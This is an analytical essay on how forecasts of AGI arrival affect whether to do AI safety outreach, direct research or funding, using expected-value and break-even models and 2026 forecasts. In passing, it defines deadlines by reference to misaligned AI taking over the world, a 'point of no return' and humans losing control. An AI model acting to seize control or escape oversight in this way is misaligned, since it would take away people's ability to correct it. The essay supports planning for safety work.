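# How AI timelines bear on the choice between outreach, direct safety research and funding

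## The question and how a forecast enters it

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will match humans across nearly all cognitive work, a threshold most people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who wants AGI to go well, perhaps because they worry that people could lose control of it, can recruit and train others, do safety research themselves, or fund research that others already have under way. These options work at different speeds. A new student might need five years to produce useful work, while a grant to a working researcher can have an effect within months. Results that come after AGI arrives are mostly too late, so the best option depends on when it arrives, which nobody knows.

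Paul Christiano put the question in roughly this form in *Timescales Matter*, a short post on the forum LessWrong from March 2011, when he was deciding what to do with his life. He wrote that his uncertainty about the date of AGI was "almost physically painful". He later led alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center.

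### Two conditionals from 2011

An interview prompted the post. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, had given up category theory and quantum gravity the year before and was interviewing people to help him decide what to do instead. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who worked on "Friendly AI", meaning self-improving AI whose goals stay compatible with human values. Baez was worried about an ecological crisis and wanted a rough guess of when AI would arrive, because if it came too late to help, perhaps he ought to work on short-term solutions.

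Yudkowsky eventually said that his own behaviour implied a median forecast of about 2030, and that he would be shocked if AI took another century. But he first argued that the date shouldn't dominate the decision. He thought people should compare causes by how much is at stake and how much one more person adds. Millions of people already worked on the environment, while almost nobody worked on Friendly AI, where failure could destroy the whole future of intelligent life. On those premises, Friendly AI is the better cause whether it is twenty years away or eighty. Baez wrote in the LessWrong thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* that the argument helped him decide against "environmentalism" in the customary sense and in favour of something new that would use his mathematics.

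Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about that comparison, but he faced a different choice. He thought he could have a significant effect on whatever field he entered, and that he could also noticeably increase the number of altruistic, clear-thinking people in the world. Both would help with the same problem, so the size of the stakes didn't favor either one, but the timing of AGI could. He wrote that long-term activism or outreach is probably pointless if AGI is likely within a couple of decades, and that working on AGI is probably pointless if AGI isn't likely this century.

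He was "rather skeptical" that AGI would come within a couple of decades, and he also thought it unlikely to arrive after the end of the century. So most of his probability lay between about 2031 and 2100, where neither of the two conditionals applies.

Christiano made his argument about that middle stretch in the comments. One reader objected that people ought to understand Friendly AI long before AGI is feasible ("Like, 200 years ago"), so a late arrival is no reason to put the work off. Christiano agreed that the understanding has to come before AGI, but argued that this doesn't make it the first thing to work on. People who learn to reason well in 2011 can do Friendly AI research in 2030, and if there are enough of them, they may get further than one person who started right away. So he thought spreading rationality was probably worth more at the margin, even to someone who cared only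 about Friendly AI.

He allowed three exceptions. AGI might arrive too soon for the new rationalists to have any significant effect. The research might be very hard to do in parallel, so later recruits couldn't make up for a late start. Or some unexpected obstruction might keep rationality from spreading. Without an argument for at least one of these, he said, he wasn't convinced that he should do anything related to AI.

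Even with AGI near, he didn't think the obvious response was to do Friendly AI research. He thought it more likely that one should fund existing research. He also mentioned influencing the AI research community, and doing research likely to lead to AGI that people could understand. He gave no reason for preferring funding, but his premise suggests one. If AGI is near, slow efforts may come too late, and becoming a researcher is slow. A donor avoids that delay by paying somebody who is already trained. But Christiano argued in the same thread that almost nobody outside Friendly AI work could judge its quality or relevance. Donors are usually outside the field, so funding may have been the easiest option to waste in 2011, even if it was also the quickest.

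Outreach also drew criticism. One commenter distrusted any cause that only spreads awareness, and wanted some of the recruits to work on Friendly AI to prove that the movement was producing people who could do it. Christiano shared the distrust but didn't think Friendly AI work could supply the proof, because the field had no standards to judge against and no concrete theoretical results. He added that most of the very capable people whom outreach needed to reach considered Friendly AI even more disconnected from reality than rationality training. He also wasn't sure that Friendly AI was the most urgent technical problem, since a better understanding of the brain might do more to improve the outcome. He therefore saw little value in a growing group of Friendly AI enthusiasts and a great deal in a growing group of rational people who cared about humanity. His position assumes that people with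 good general habits will find the right problem when the time comes.

Other readers challenged the dates. One thought everybody's estimates rested on so little data that the error bars were larger than the values, and advised Christiano to give up the feeling that he could do better. Another pointed him to the Uncertain Future, a web tool that builds a forecast from its components. Christiano hadn't found it much help, because the components, such as how hard AI is and how closely one must simulate a brain, were about as uncertain as the forecast itself. A third compared the situation to a strategy game in which a good player builds up capacity early and then switches to racing for the finish, and found a median of 2030 annoyingly close to the switching point.

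One comment argued the reverse, that a late arrival may be a reason to do more safety work. The longer AGI takes, the better the hardware it will start on, and the more abruptly humans may lose control of it. Christiano's conditionals treat the date only as a deadline, but the date also affects how dangerous the arrival is and how much good a given piece of research does.

### The options and their delays

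Christiano meant rationality outreach, which teaches people to reason better and to care about the long-term future without steering them to one cause. Targeted outreach recruits and trains people specifically for AI safety work. Direct research is work on making advanced AI safe, which in the 2011 debate meant Friendly AI research. Funding means paying for such research while it is under way. Paying for a training programme counts as outreach, because funding takes as long to have an effect as the activity it pays for.

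The payoff delay, L, is the number of years between an effort and its first useful result. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists kinds of work that can be very valuable but take years to produce results, including training promising students, completing a PhD, founding a research field, building a movement and writing a book. The list covers both outreach and much of what people would call research, so research is not always the quicker option. The delay also depends on the person. A machine-learning engineer might do useful safety research within a year, whereas an undergraduate who chooses research must first complete a PhD or something like it, so their delay may be as long as that of a recruiting drive.

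### From a date to a distribution

Let T be the number of years until AGI arrives. If everybody knew that T was 12, a project with a delay under twelve years would keep all its value and a slower project would be worthless. Christiano's conditionals are close to this, since in each he considers what to do if AGI is likely to arrive within a given period.

Nobody knows T, and Ord argues that nobody should claim to know it even approximately. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone who gives a narrow forecast is assuming their peers are wrong, when about half the time those peers will turn out to have judged better. Second, many of those people have broad distributions themselves. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known proponents of early dates. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least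 as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

A timeline, then, is a probability distribution over T, and the way to use one is to add up across it. The expected value of an option is

$$EV = \sum_t P(T = t) \times V(t)$$

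where V(t) is the good that the option does if AGI arrives in t years. In words: for each possible arrival date, multiply the probability of that date by what the option would achieve in that case, and then sum. In the simplest version an option achieves nothing if AGI arrives before its delay is up, and a fixed amount V if AGI arrives later. The sum then shrinks to V × P(T > L), the full value times the chance that the work is in time.

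Ord applies this to a book. He estimates a delay of about five years to plan the book, get a deal, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait another year or more for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI (roughly, AI capable enough to change civilisation) about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without the deadline. Ord used to assume a larger loss. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't time to write another, but he now thinks that argument was weaker than he had believed.

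The same calculation works for other delays. Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. A project keeps about 90% of its value after a three-year delay and about half after twelve years. To match a project that pays off at once, a five-year project has to be 1.25 times as good and a twelve-year project twice as good. Ord points out that people's best option is quite often several times better than their next best, so a twofold penalty won't always change the choice. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

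Someone who instead planned around the median, treating 2038 as the date, would give the book its full value and a fifteen-year project none, although on Ord's distribution the fifteen-year project keeps somewhat under half its value. Planning around the most likely period is no better. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who assumed the next term would be wrong about two times in three, and would not have prepared for an earlier or later date.

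The 80% is arguably too high, because it treats a book as worthless until year five and fully effective from then on, whereas books keep finding readers over time. If transformative AI came in year six, Ord's next book would have had one year of influence instead of twenty, so a more careful V(t) would rise gradually instead of jumping. This also applies to outreach, probably more strongly, because the people one recruits may recruit others. V(t) also depends on how many other people are working on the problem. Ord notes that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which raises the value of direct work now, and he thinks that in some cases this matters more than the risk of being late.

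Baez doubted that one should maximise expected value at all, and had written elsewhere that he was risk-averse about charity. In the thread about his interview, a commenter objected with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions is maximising the expected value of some function. On this view, a cautious person should express caution in the values they assign to outcomes, and need not reject the sum. Baez conceded that he had put his point poorly. He meant that he might prefer a high chance of doing a small good, such as teaching mathematics, to a tiny chance of doing an enormous one, and that neither preference need be irrational. He also replied that the theorem assumes a known set of options that one can rank, which somebody changing career doesn't have. He seems right about careers in general. Here, though, there are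 three options with rough delays for each, so the set is reasonably well defined, and the difficulty lies mostly in V(t), which nobody has measured well. A cautious person can still use the sum and give less weight to the very large payoffs.

### Which arrival?

T could also count down to different events. Under the heading "Time until what?", *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) lists some candidates: the development of an AI system with given capabilities, the point at which AI has taken over AI research, the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover. These could be weeks or years apart.

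For planning, T should be the moment after which one's work can no longer help. Ord chooses his threshold with this in mind. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with ours) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He says plans that mature after that point are likely to be seriously disrupted. Some work may have an earlier deadline. If AI companies hand AI research over to AI systems, a method for controlling those systems has to exist before the handover, even if the wider economy looks much the same for another year. The forecast date for full automation of all jobs would then be too late to plan by.

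### Where forecasts stood at the end of 2026

Forecasts moved a good deal in 2026, mostly towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its numbers several times. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier.

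The large change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

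Other forecasts from 2026 cover a much wider span. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's views and those of Ege Erdil, who has long argued for later dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the definition used by an expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's dates are in the institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports the forecast of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The figure for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, comes from its list of AGI questions in late July.

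| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | November |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 | November |
| Hassabis, reported by Tom's Guide | AGI, with no precise definition | 2028 or 2029 | October |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", as the site defines it | October 2032 | July |
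| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years | March |

Some of the spread comes from the definitions. Metaculus's forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, four years earlier than its forecast for the "first general AI system", though the same kind of crowd answered both questions. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so the implied probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5, treating the panel's medians as if one person held them).

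The definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because Kokotajlo and Erdil also differed when they answered the same question. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Patel reports that they agreed this was not a huge difference, and that even a 20% chance required a serious plan.

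The November revision relies heavily on one report, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues wrote in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their various methods put the superhuman researcher somewhere between February 2027 and mid-2028. These estimates are not fully independent, because several of the methods extrapolate from similar evidence about AI companies' own research, some of it self-reported. *Quickly, There's No Time* accepts the direction of the update but keeps the probability for 2027 below one half. It adds that it would be surprising to see nothing close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

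*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that forecasts of short timelines rest on benchmarks that overstate AI's abilities. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can score. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI managed much shorter tasks when the work was messy. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This objection is serious because research is mostly messy work. It doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company on which the essay has little data.

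However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everybody had expected less than happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the heads of AI companies mostly erred towards optimism, and only slightly. This is a reason to suspect that the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast is too late, though eighteen months of misses on near-term capabilities can't show by how many years. Forecasts are also harder to use when they don't define their terms. As Lee points out, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score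 it.

Christiano's own view has changed more than most. In 2011 he was sceptical about the next couple of decades, a period that ends in 2031. In a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

The choice of forecast matters far more for options that take a long time to produce results. A recruiting effort with a delay of about 25 years, like the long-term outreach Christiano was considering, keeps about 60% of its value on the panel's numbers. It keeps about 10% on the distribution Kokotajlo held in March, and presumably less after the November revision. A five-year book keeps 80% of its value on Ord's distribution and under half on Kokotajlo's from March. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a book begun now has a 35–65% chance of being too late before its author finishes the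 second year of work. A grant that produces results in six months loses little value on any of these forecasts.

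## Outreach: delay, growth and the break-even horizon

A year of outreach produces people who may do research later, after several steps that each take time and lose some of them. Suppose an organiser at a university talks to sixty students in a year. Ten become interested enough to read seriously about AI safety, four go on to a PhD or a training programme, and one gets a research job. That person may stay for a long career or leave after a couple of years. These numbers are illustrative, but most recruiting works roughly like this. The pass rates multiply, so a low rate at one step can greatly reduce the number of researchers, and the total delay is the sum of the delays at each step.

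The pass rates determine k, the number of researchers that a year of outreach adds, excluding anyone who would have become a safety researcher anyway. The delays add up to L, the payoff delay.

### The break-even horizon

In the simplest model, the k researchers all start after L years, and each adds one research-year every year until AGI arrives at T. If T is later than L, the year of outreach pays

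$$k \times (T - L)$$

research-years, and if T is earlier it pays nothing. A year of direct research pays 1. Outreach draws level at the break-even horizon,

$$T^* = L + \frac{1}{k}$$

Here L is the wait before recruits start work, and 1/k is how long they then need to make up for the year spent recruiting them. With k = 0.3, ten organisers who each spend a year recruiting find three researchers, who need 3.3 years to do the ten years of work that the organisers gave up.

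For outreach to machine-learning engineers who can retrain within a year, L = 1 and k = 0.3 give a break-even horizon of about 4.3 years, or early 2031 for someone starting at the end of 2026. First-year undergraduates still have a degree and a PhD ahead of them, so their L might be 8. With the same k, their horizon is about 11.3 years, or early 2038, which is close to Ord's median for transformative AI. Someone who shares Ord's forecast would therefore give student outreach a roughly 50% chance of breaking even. That chance alone doesn't determine the expected value, because the return keeps growing after the horizon. If AGI takes twenty years, a year of outreach yields 5.7 research-years when spent on engineers and 3.6 when spent on students.

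The break-even horizon for the engineers depends almost entirely on k, falling from eleven years at k = 0.1 to two years at k = 1. For the students, it is at least eight years however successful the outreach is. An organiser who expects AGI within eight years therefore has good reason to recruit other people rather than try to get better at recruiting first-years.

### Leavers, latecomers and recruits who recruit

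Some recruits leave. If they leave at a constant rate d, each has contributed (1 − e^(−ds))/d research-years after s years in the field, instead of s, and the horizon becomes

$$T^* = L - \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(1 - \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

At 10% a year this adds less than a year to the horizon when k is 0.3. But the formula has no solution once d reaches k. A recruit stays for 1/d years on average, so a year of outreach can yield at most k/d research-years. An organiser with k = 0.1 whose recruits stay for eight years on average gets at most 0.8 research-years, and never catches up with direct research however late AGI comes.

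If half of an organiser's recruits would have entered the field without outreach, k falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the break-even time doubles to 6.7 years. A less obvious problem is that some recruits would have entered anyway, but later. If outreach brings someone in three years sooner, it adds at most three research-years per recruit, or 0.9 per year of outreach at k = 0.3. This is less than the year the organiser spent, so the outreach never makes up for that year, even if AGI is a century away.

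In outreach's favour, recruits may bring in other people. If the group that descends from one year's outreach grows at a steady rate r, the payoff is

$$k \times \frac{e^{r(T-L)} - 1}{r}$$

Growth of 20% a year shortens the students' break-even horizon only from 11.3 to 10.6 years, because it has had little time to compound by then. After twenty years, though, the students have yielded about 15 research-years instead of 3.6. So growth barely changes when outreach breaks even, but it makes outreach much more valuable if AGI is far away.

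| Assumption (k = 0.3 before any change) | Horizon in years, L = 1 | Horizon in years, L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves, no growth | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Recruits leave at 10% a year | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| Half would have come anyway | 7.7 | 14.7 |
| Half would have come anyway, and recruits leave at 10% a year | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| Recruits' numbers grow at 20% a year | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| All would have come three years later | never | never |

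Counting only the people who leave adds about 0.7 years to the break-even horizon, and counting only those who would have come anyway adds 3.3. Counting both adds 7.7 years, because each loss makes the other worse.

The growth row overstates the case for student outreach. If the students start recruiting only once they have research jobs, and again recruit first-years, the next generation begins work in year sixteen, but the formula leaves out this delay. It also assumes no growth from direct research, even though researchers can mentor new researchers, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out, so someone doing research often does some outreach too. And a group whose members only recruit will probably convince fewer people than a group with research results to show.

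### The haste consideration

In the best-known argument for recruiting first, this compounding is a reason to hurry. In *The haste consideration*, a post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wage (2012) claimed that resources for improving the world are worth vastly more if one has them sooner. The post is about effective altruists, people who devote much of their lives to doing as much good as possible. Wage guessed that most people could recruit somebody at least as effective as themselves in under two years if they were strategic about it.

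He then compared two worlds. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years, then do as much good as you can for the rest of your life. In the second, you spend the two years convincing one such person and do nothing afterwards. The second world turns out at least as well, because the recruit is at least as good at improving the world as you are. Two years of recruiting can therefore be worth as much as the rest of your career, and if you keep working afterwards, your own work adds to the recruit's. Wage concluded that people choosing a career should look closely at how they would spend the next few years, and should count years of study with no altruistic output as a major drawback.

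Many people objected that with a longer career you might convince ten others. Wage replied that the recruit would then do something at least as good, because "at least as effective as you" includes being as good at recruiting. The reply is valid, but it makes the premise much harder to satisfy, because the recruit can match your ten only if there are still ten people left to convince by then.

An AGI deadline alone doesn't refute Wage's comparison, because it ends your career and the recruit's at the same time, but the recruit's training time weakens it. If AGI is six years away, you have four years left after two years of recruiting, while a recruit who needs three years of training has one. Wage also compares recruiting with the work you would do later, whereas someone choosing between outreach and research wants to compare it with research done now. If AGI is three years away, two years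 of recruiting produce one year of work from a recruit who needs no training, while immediate research produces two. Close to the deadline, then, recruiting may be the wrong use of the next two years even if Wage is right that they are the most valuable.

If each person recruits one other every two years, a movement doubles every two years, or grows by 41% annually. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, which appeared nine years after Wage's post, reports that effective altruism grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but by only about 10% a year by 2018–2020, with a similar pattern in AI safety. It attributes the slowdown to movements levelling off once their ideas have reached the people who are open to them. Earlier outreach then only brings the movement to its full size sooner.

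How much a delay in outreach matters depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose a field has 100 researchers in its first year, then 200, 400, 700, 900, and 1,000 in every year after that. A one-year head start means beginning at 200. If AGI arrives after three years, the head start raises the total from 700 research-years to 1,300, or by 86%. If AGI arrives after twenty years, it raises the total from 17,300 to 18,200, or by about 5%. A head start matters most when the field is still growing steeply when AGI arrives. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for hurrying with outreach that works quickly, but they remove the case for outreach that works too slowly to help before AGI arrives.

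The same post makes two further criticisms. The first is that recruiting gets harder for each person over time, because best friends are the easiest to convince, then other friends, then friends of friends. It gets harder again after the recruiter leaves university. Its author had sometimes advised students to limit the time they spent recruiting, and very roughly put the optimum at one full-time month for some people and a full-time year for others. The second criticism is that recruits may not follow when the recruiter's ideas change. Effective altruism presented itself as a question to keep asking, but members became set in their habits, and people complained when leaders moved on to what those leaders considered higher priorities.

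A commenter replied that the chance of changing your mind is a reason to recruit. Suppose a year of recruiting in 2015 yields two years of work by others, and by 2020 you have moved to a cause that you consider ten times better. If a quarter of your recruits move with you, they provide six months of work on the new cause, which is worth five years on the old one. Direct work in 2015 would have provided one year on the old cause. On these numbers, outreach wins as long as more than 5% of recruits follow you. The author accepted the arithmetic but still thought recruitment a poor answer to uncertainty, because people who join for one cause rarely switch, and because recruiters harden their own views and lose time they could have spent thinking. Both can be right, since the 5% threshold is low but depends on the new cause being ten times better. If it is only twice as good, the threshold is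 25%. The author's observation that people rarely switch also counts against Christiano's hope that people with good general habits would find the right problem when the time came.

### How fast the field has grown

Forethought puts the historical growth of effective altruism at 10–25% a year and thinks a similar pace could plausibly continue for another ten or twenty years. A movement doubles in size in about seven years at 10% and in about three at 25%. It can also fade, drift in its values or lose its resources, and Forethought would allow for this by using a lower growth rate.

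AI safety has grown near the top of that range. In 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on policy, governance and related work. By September 2025 there were about 600 and 500 respectively. The technical numbers from 2010 to 2025 best fit an exponential curve with growth of 21% a year, while the non-technical numbers fit a straight line well. These are rough figures from web searches and from estimates of staff numbers based on organisations' websites. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was listed with 10 technical staff, but a member put the true number at 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25, but an employee thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The count also misses people who work on safety at places that don't use the label, so the total is probably too low.

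A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. It identified 744 AI safety papers in 2025 and 999 in 2026, even though the third conference of 2026 had not yet taken place. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 6.1% to 8.3%. Paper counts don't directly measure the number of researchers, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy, but the field was clearly still expanding.

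Much of this expansion came from outside the organisations that do the recruiting. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text was available did. Researchers may now take up safety because AI is in the news and the problems are interesting, in which case a growing share of recruits would have come anyway. But earlier outreach may also have made the subject respectable, in which case some of those papers are its delayed result. Either way, the field's growth rate can't be used as r in the formula above, because it includes everyone who arrives for any reason, and r should count only the people who come because of one's own recruits.

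### How long training takes and where it leads

The best evidence on training comes from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs fellows with established researchers in Berkeley, London or remotely. MATS had trained 446 fellows in the four years before its twelve-week summer 2026 programme. Applications for that programme closed in January and it ended in August, so a fellow who found work soon afterwards went from application to job in well under a year. That supports L = 1, but only for people who are nearly ready. A beginner also needs time to produce some research output, which applicants need in practice to get in, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director.

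MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 found 83–100% at AI safety organisations among cohorts with 4 to 20 respondents each, though MATS's summary of the survey gives 50–80% or more. Only 123 alumni answered, and successful alumni were more likely to respond. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

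A placement rate is weak evidence about k because it doesn't show what the fellows would have done otherwise. Kidd has argued that fellows should be compared with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. On that view, many fellows would have tried to enter the field anyway, and MATS makes them faster, better or better connected. Fellows who already had safety research experience generally thought the programme was significantly better than their alternatives, or critical for finding collaborators. In the survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Unlike better skills, a stronger résumé may only decide which of two capable people gets a job, without adding to the field's total output.

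Junior jobs are scarce. Some 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, against roughly 1,100 working in the whole field a year earlier. If even half of them found safety jobs, the field would about double in a year. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise juniors, so even with money available they hire mainly people who need little supervision. Three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently. One more beginner may therefore add almost nothing to the number of working researchers, while one more person who can supervise may add several. For outreach, k depends heavily on whom it reaches, and at present experienced people look better on both k and L.

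The organisations MATS interviewed expect demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over more of that work, and research taste and judgement to become more valuable. An undergraduate who hears about AI safety in 2026 and needs five years of training would be looking for a first job when the usual first jobs have become rare, even if AGI hasn't arrived. The deadline for such a student to start work may therefore come before T.

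The timelines MATS plans around suit programmes with a short delay. In January Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he considered 2033 a decent median for AGI, with a 20% chance by 2028, and that he gave extra weight to the earlier dates because they might be more dangerous. If AGI is seven years away and k = 0.3, a programme with L = 1 yields 1.8 research-years per year of outreach, while one that starts with first-year undergraduates yields none.

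### The 2023 cost-effectiveness models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, commissioned the most detailed attempt to calculate the value of outreach, a set of models of several recruiting programmes that includes *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI withstand inputs meant to fool it). Work counts for more if the topic is more relevant or the researcher is more able. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.

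The simplest version has ten undergraduates, a budget of $200,000, and a 2% chance that each student becomes a scientist. Any student who does starts in two years and works for 58, so the expected yield is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research-years per student, or 11.6 in total. The full model also adjusts for ability, the relevance of the work, productivity at different ages, the chance of leaving AI, and a discount for later research. It sums the adjusted research-years over sixty years and subtracts what the same people would have done without the programme. This includes most of the corrections discussed above, but not the effect of recruits who go on to recruit others.

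In the model, a student group at a top university produces 140 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars. Research stipends for undergraduates produce 340, a summer course 19, and the Atlas Fellowship, an expensive programme for high-school students, 4.7. Funding an exceptionally able scientist for a year produces 170, so the student group is about as cost-effective as paying for research directly.

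Delay greatly reduced these totals. The student group's total was 2,800 before the adjustments for productivity, leaving and delay. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so a research-year eight years away counts for about 17% of one today. According to the post, the discount reflects how quickly young research fields grow and how much early work shapes them, and shorter timelines would raise it. A 20% discount lowers the total as much as a 20% chance of AGI every year would, which implies a median about three years away. The model therefore already penalized slow outreach as heavily as a very short timeline would, even without counting the deadline.

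The student group, which included PhD students who start research sooner, ranked first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. This ordering is more trustworthy than the totals, because the inputs were "first-pass guesses" and switching between two plausible views about which research matters can change a result a thousandfold. For example, the project estimated that a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference produced 29,000 research years per million dollars, largely because the event reached people for about $15 each and the project assumed that a very slight shift in their research would last for years. It is hard to check whether such a shift happened at all.

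### Students, researchers and officials

By 2022 organisers were arguing about whether the decisive time for AI safety movement building had come. One proposal was that people recruiting for effective altruism in general should hand that work to a competent successor and recruit for AI safety instead. A reader replied that if timelines are short, the decisive time has already passed. If AGI was five years away, the reader expected movement building among undergraduates not to matter at all, and if it was ten years away, one might say it had "almost run its course". With L = 8 and k = 0.3, the formula gives a similar result, with a payoff of zero if AGI is five years away and 0.6 research-years if it is ten.

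The reader then added that this applied only to undergraduates, and that outreach to technology executives, policymakers and established machine-learning researchers would follow a different timeline. Another participant thought this distinction was the key to the dispute. They cited a competition, then under way, to find good arguments for AI safety that might persuade researchers at graduate level and above. They thought the best time for that kind of outreach could fall within the last five years before AGI, although starting earlier was probably better for changing norms. Good arguments would also help people direct the panic towards something constructive if a sudden advance caused one. The same participant doubted that general organisers could simply switch to this kind of outreach, since the audience and the background knowledge are so different, and advised anyone who wanted to try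 to spend more than twenty hours learning about AI safety first.

The people who distinguished between audiences had the better argument, and the distinction matters more in 2026 than it did then. Established researchers and officials don't need eight years of education: a researcher can change topic within months, and an official can act on a good argument in the next decision. Nobody has measured k for officials, and it would be an odd thing to measure, because a persuaded official produces a rule or a budget instead of research-years. Some political outreach is also slow. Forethought expects support for candidates in state or junior national offices to be worth more if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 or 2045 than if it comes in 2027, because those politicians need time to rise to more influential posts.

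## What rationality outreach has produced

In 2011 Christiano preferred rationality outreach to recruiting for any particular cause. He expected people who reason well and care about the long-term future to find the most important work on their own. Others tried a similar approach, and fifteen years is long enough for even a slow programme to show results.

For rationality outreach to help with AI safety, teaching has to improve people's reasoning, and the improvement has to last. Better reasoning then has to change what people work on, which it may not do if they already have a career and colleagues who see nothing wrong with it. They also have to be good at the new work, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as clear thinking. All of this has to happen before AGI arrives, and to people who wouldn't have taken up the work without the outreach.

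Even if many of a rationality programme's alumni go on to work in AI safety, the programme may not have taught them to think any better. They may have made friends at the workshops who worried about AI, and started worrying too. That might still be good for AI safety, but the programme would have worked as targeted outreach, and its success would give no reason to expect alumni to find the right problem when their friends had missed it.

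### The credibility dispute

A commenter in the *Timescales Matter* thread wanted some recruits to do Friendly AI (FAI) research as proof of the movement's ability. The commenter feared that members might otherwise just recruit each other and profess "Yay FAI!"

Christiano replied that most well-educated people couldn't tell the Singularity Institute's research apart from "a particularly emphatic declaration of 'Yay FAI!'" If so, the research proved nothing to them. He also thought that even a vague connection with the institute made it harder for someone to argue credibly about the future of humanity. But he worried about his own option too, writing that rationality taught without good grounding would almost certainly cease to be rationality. He rejected Friendly AI research as the grounding and didn't say what should replace it.

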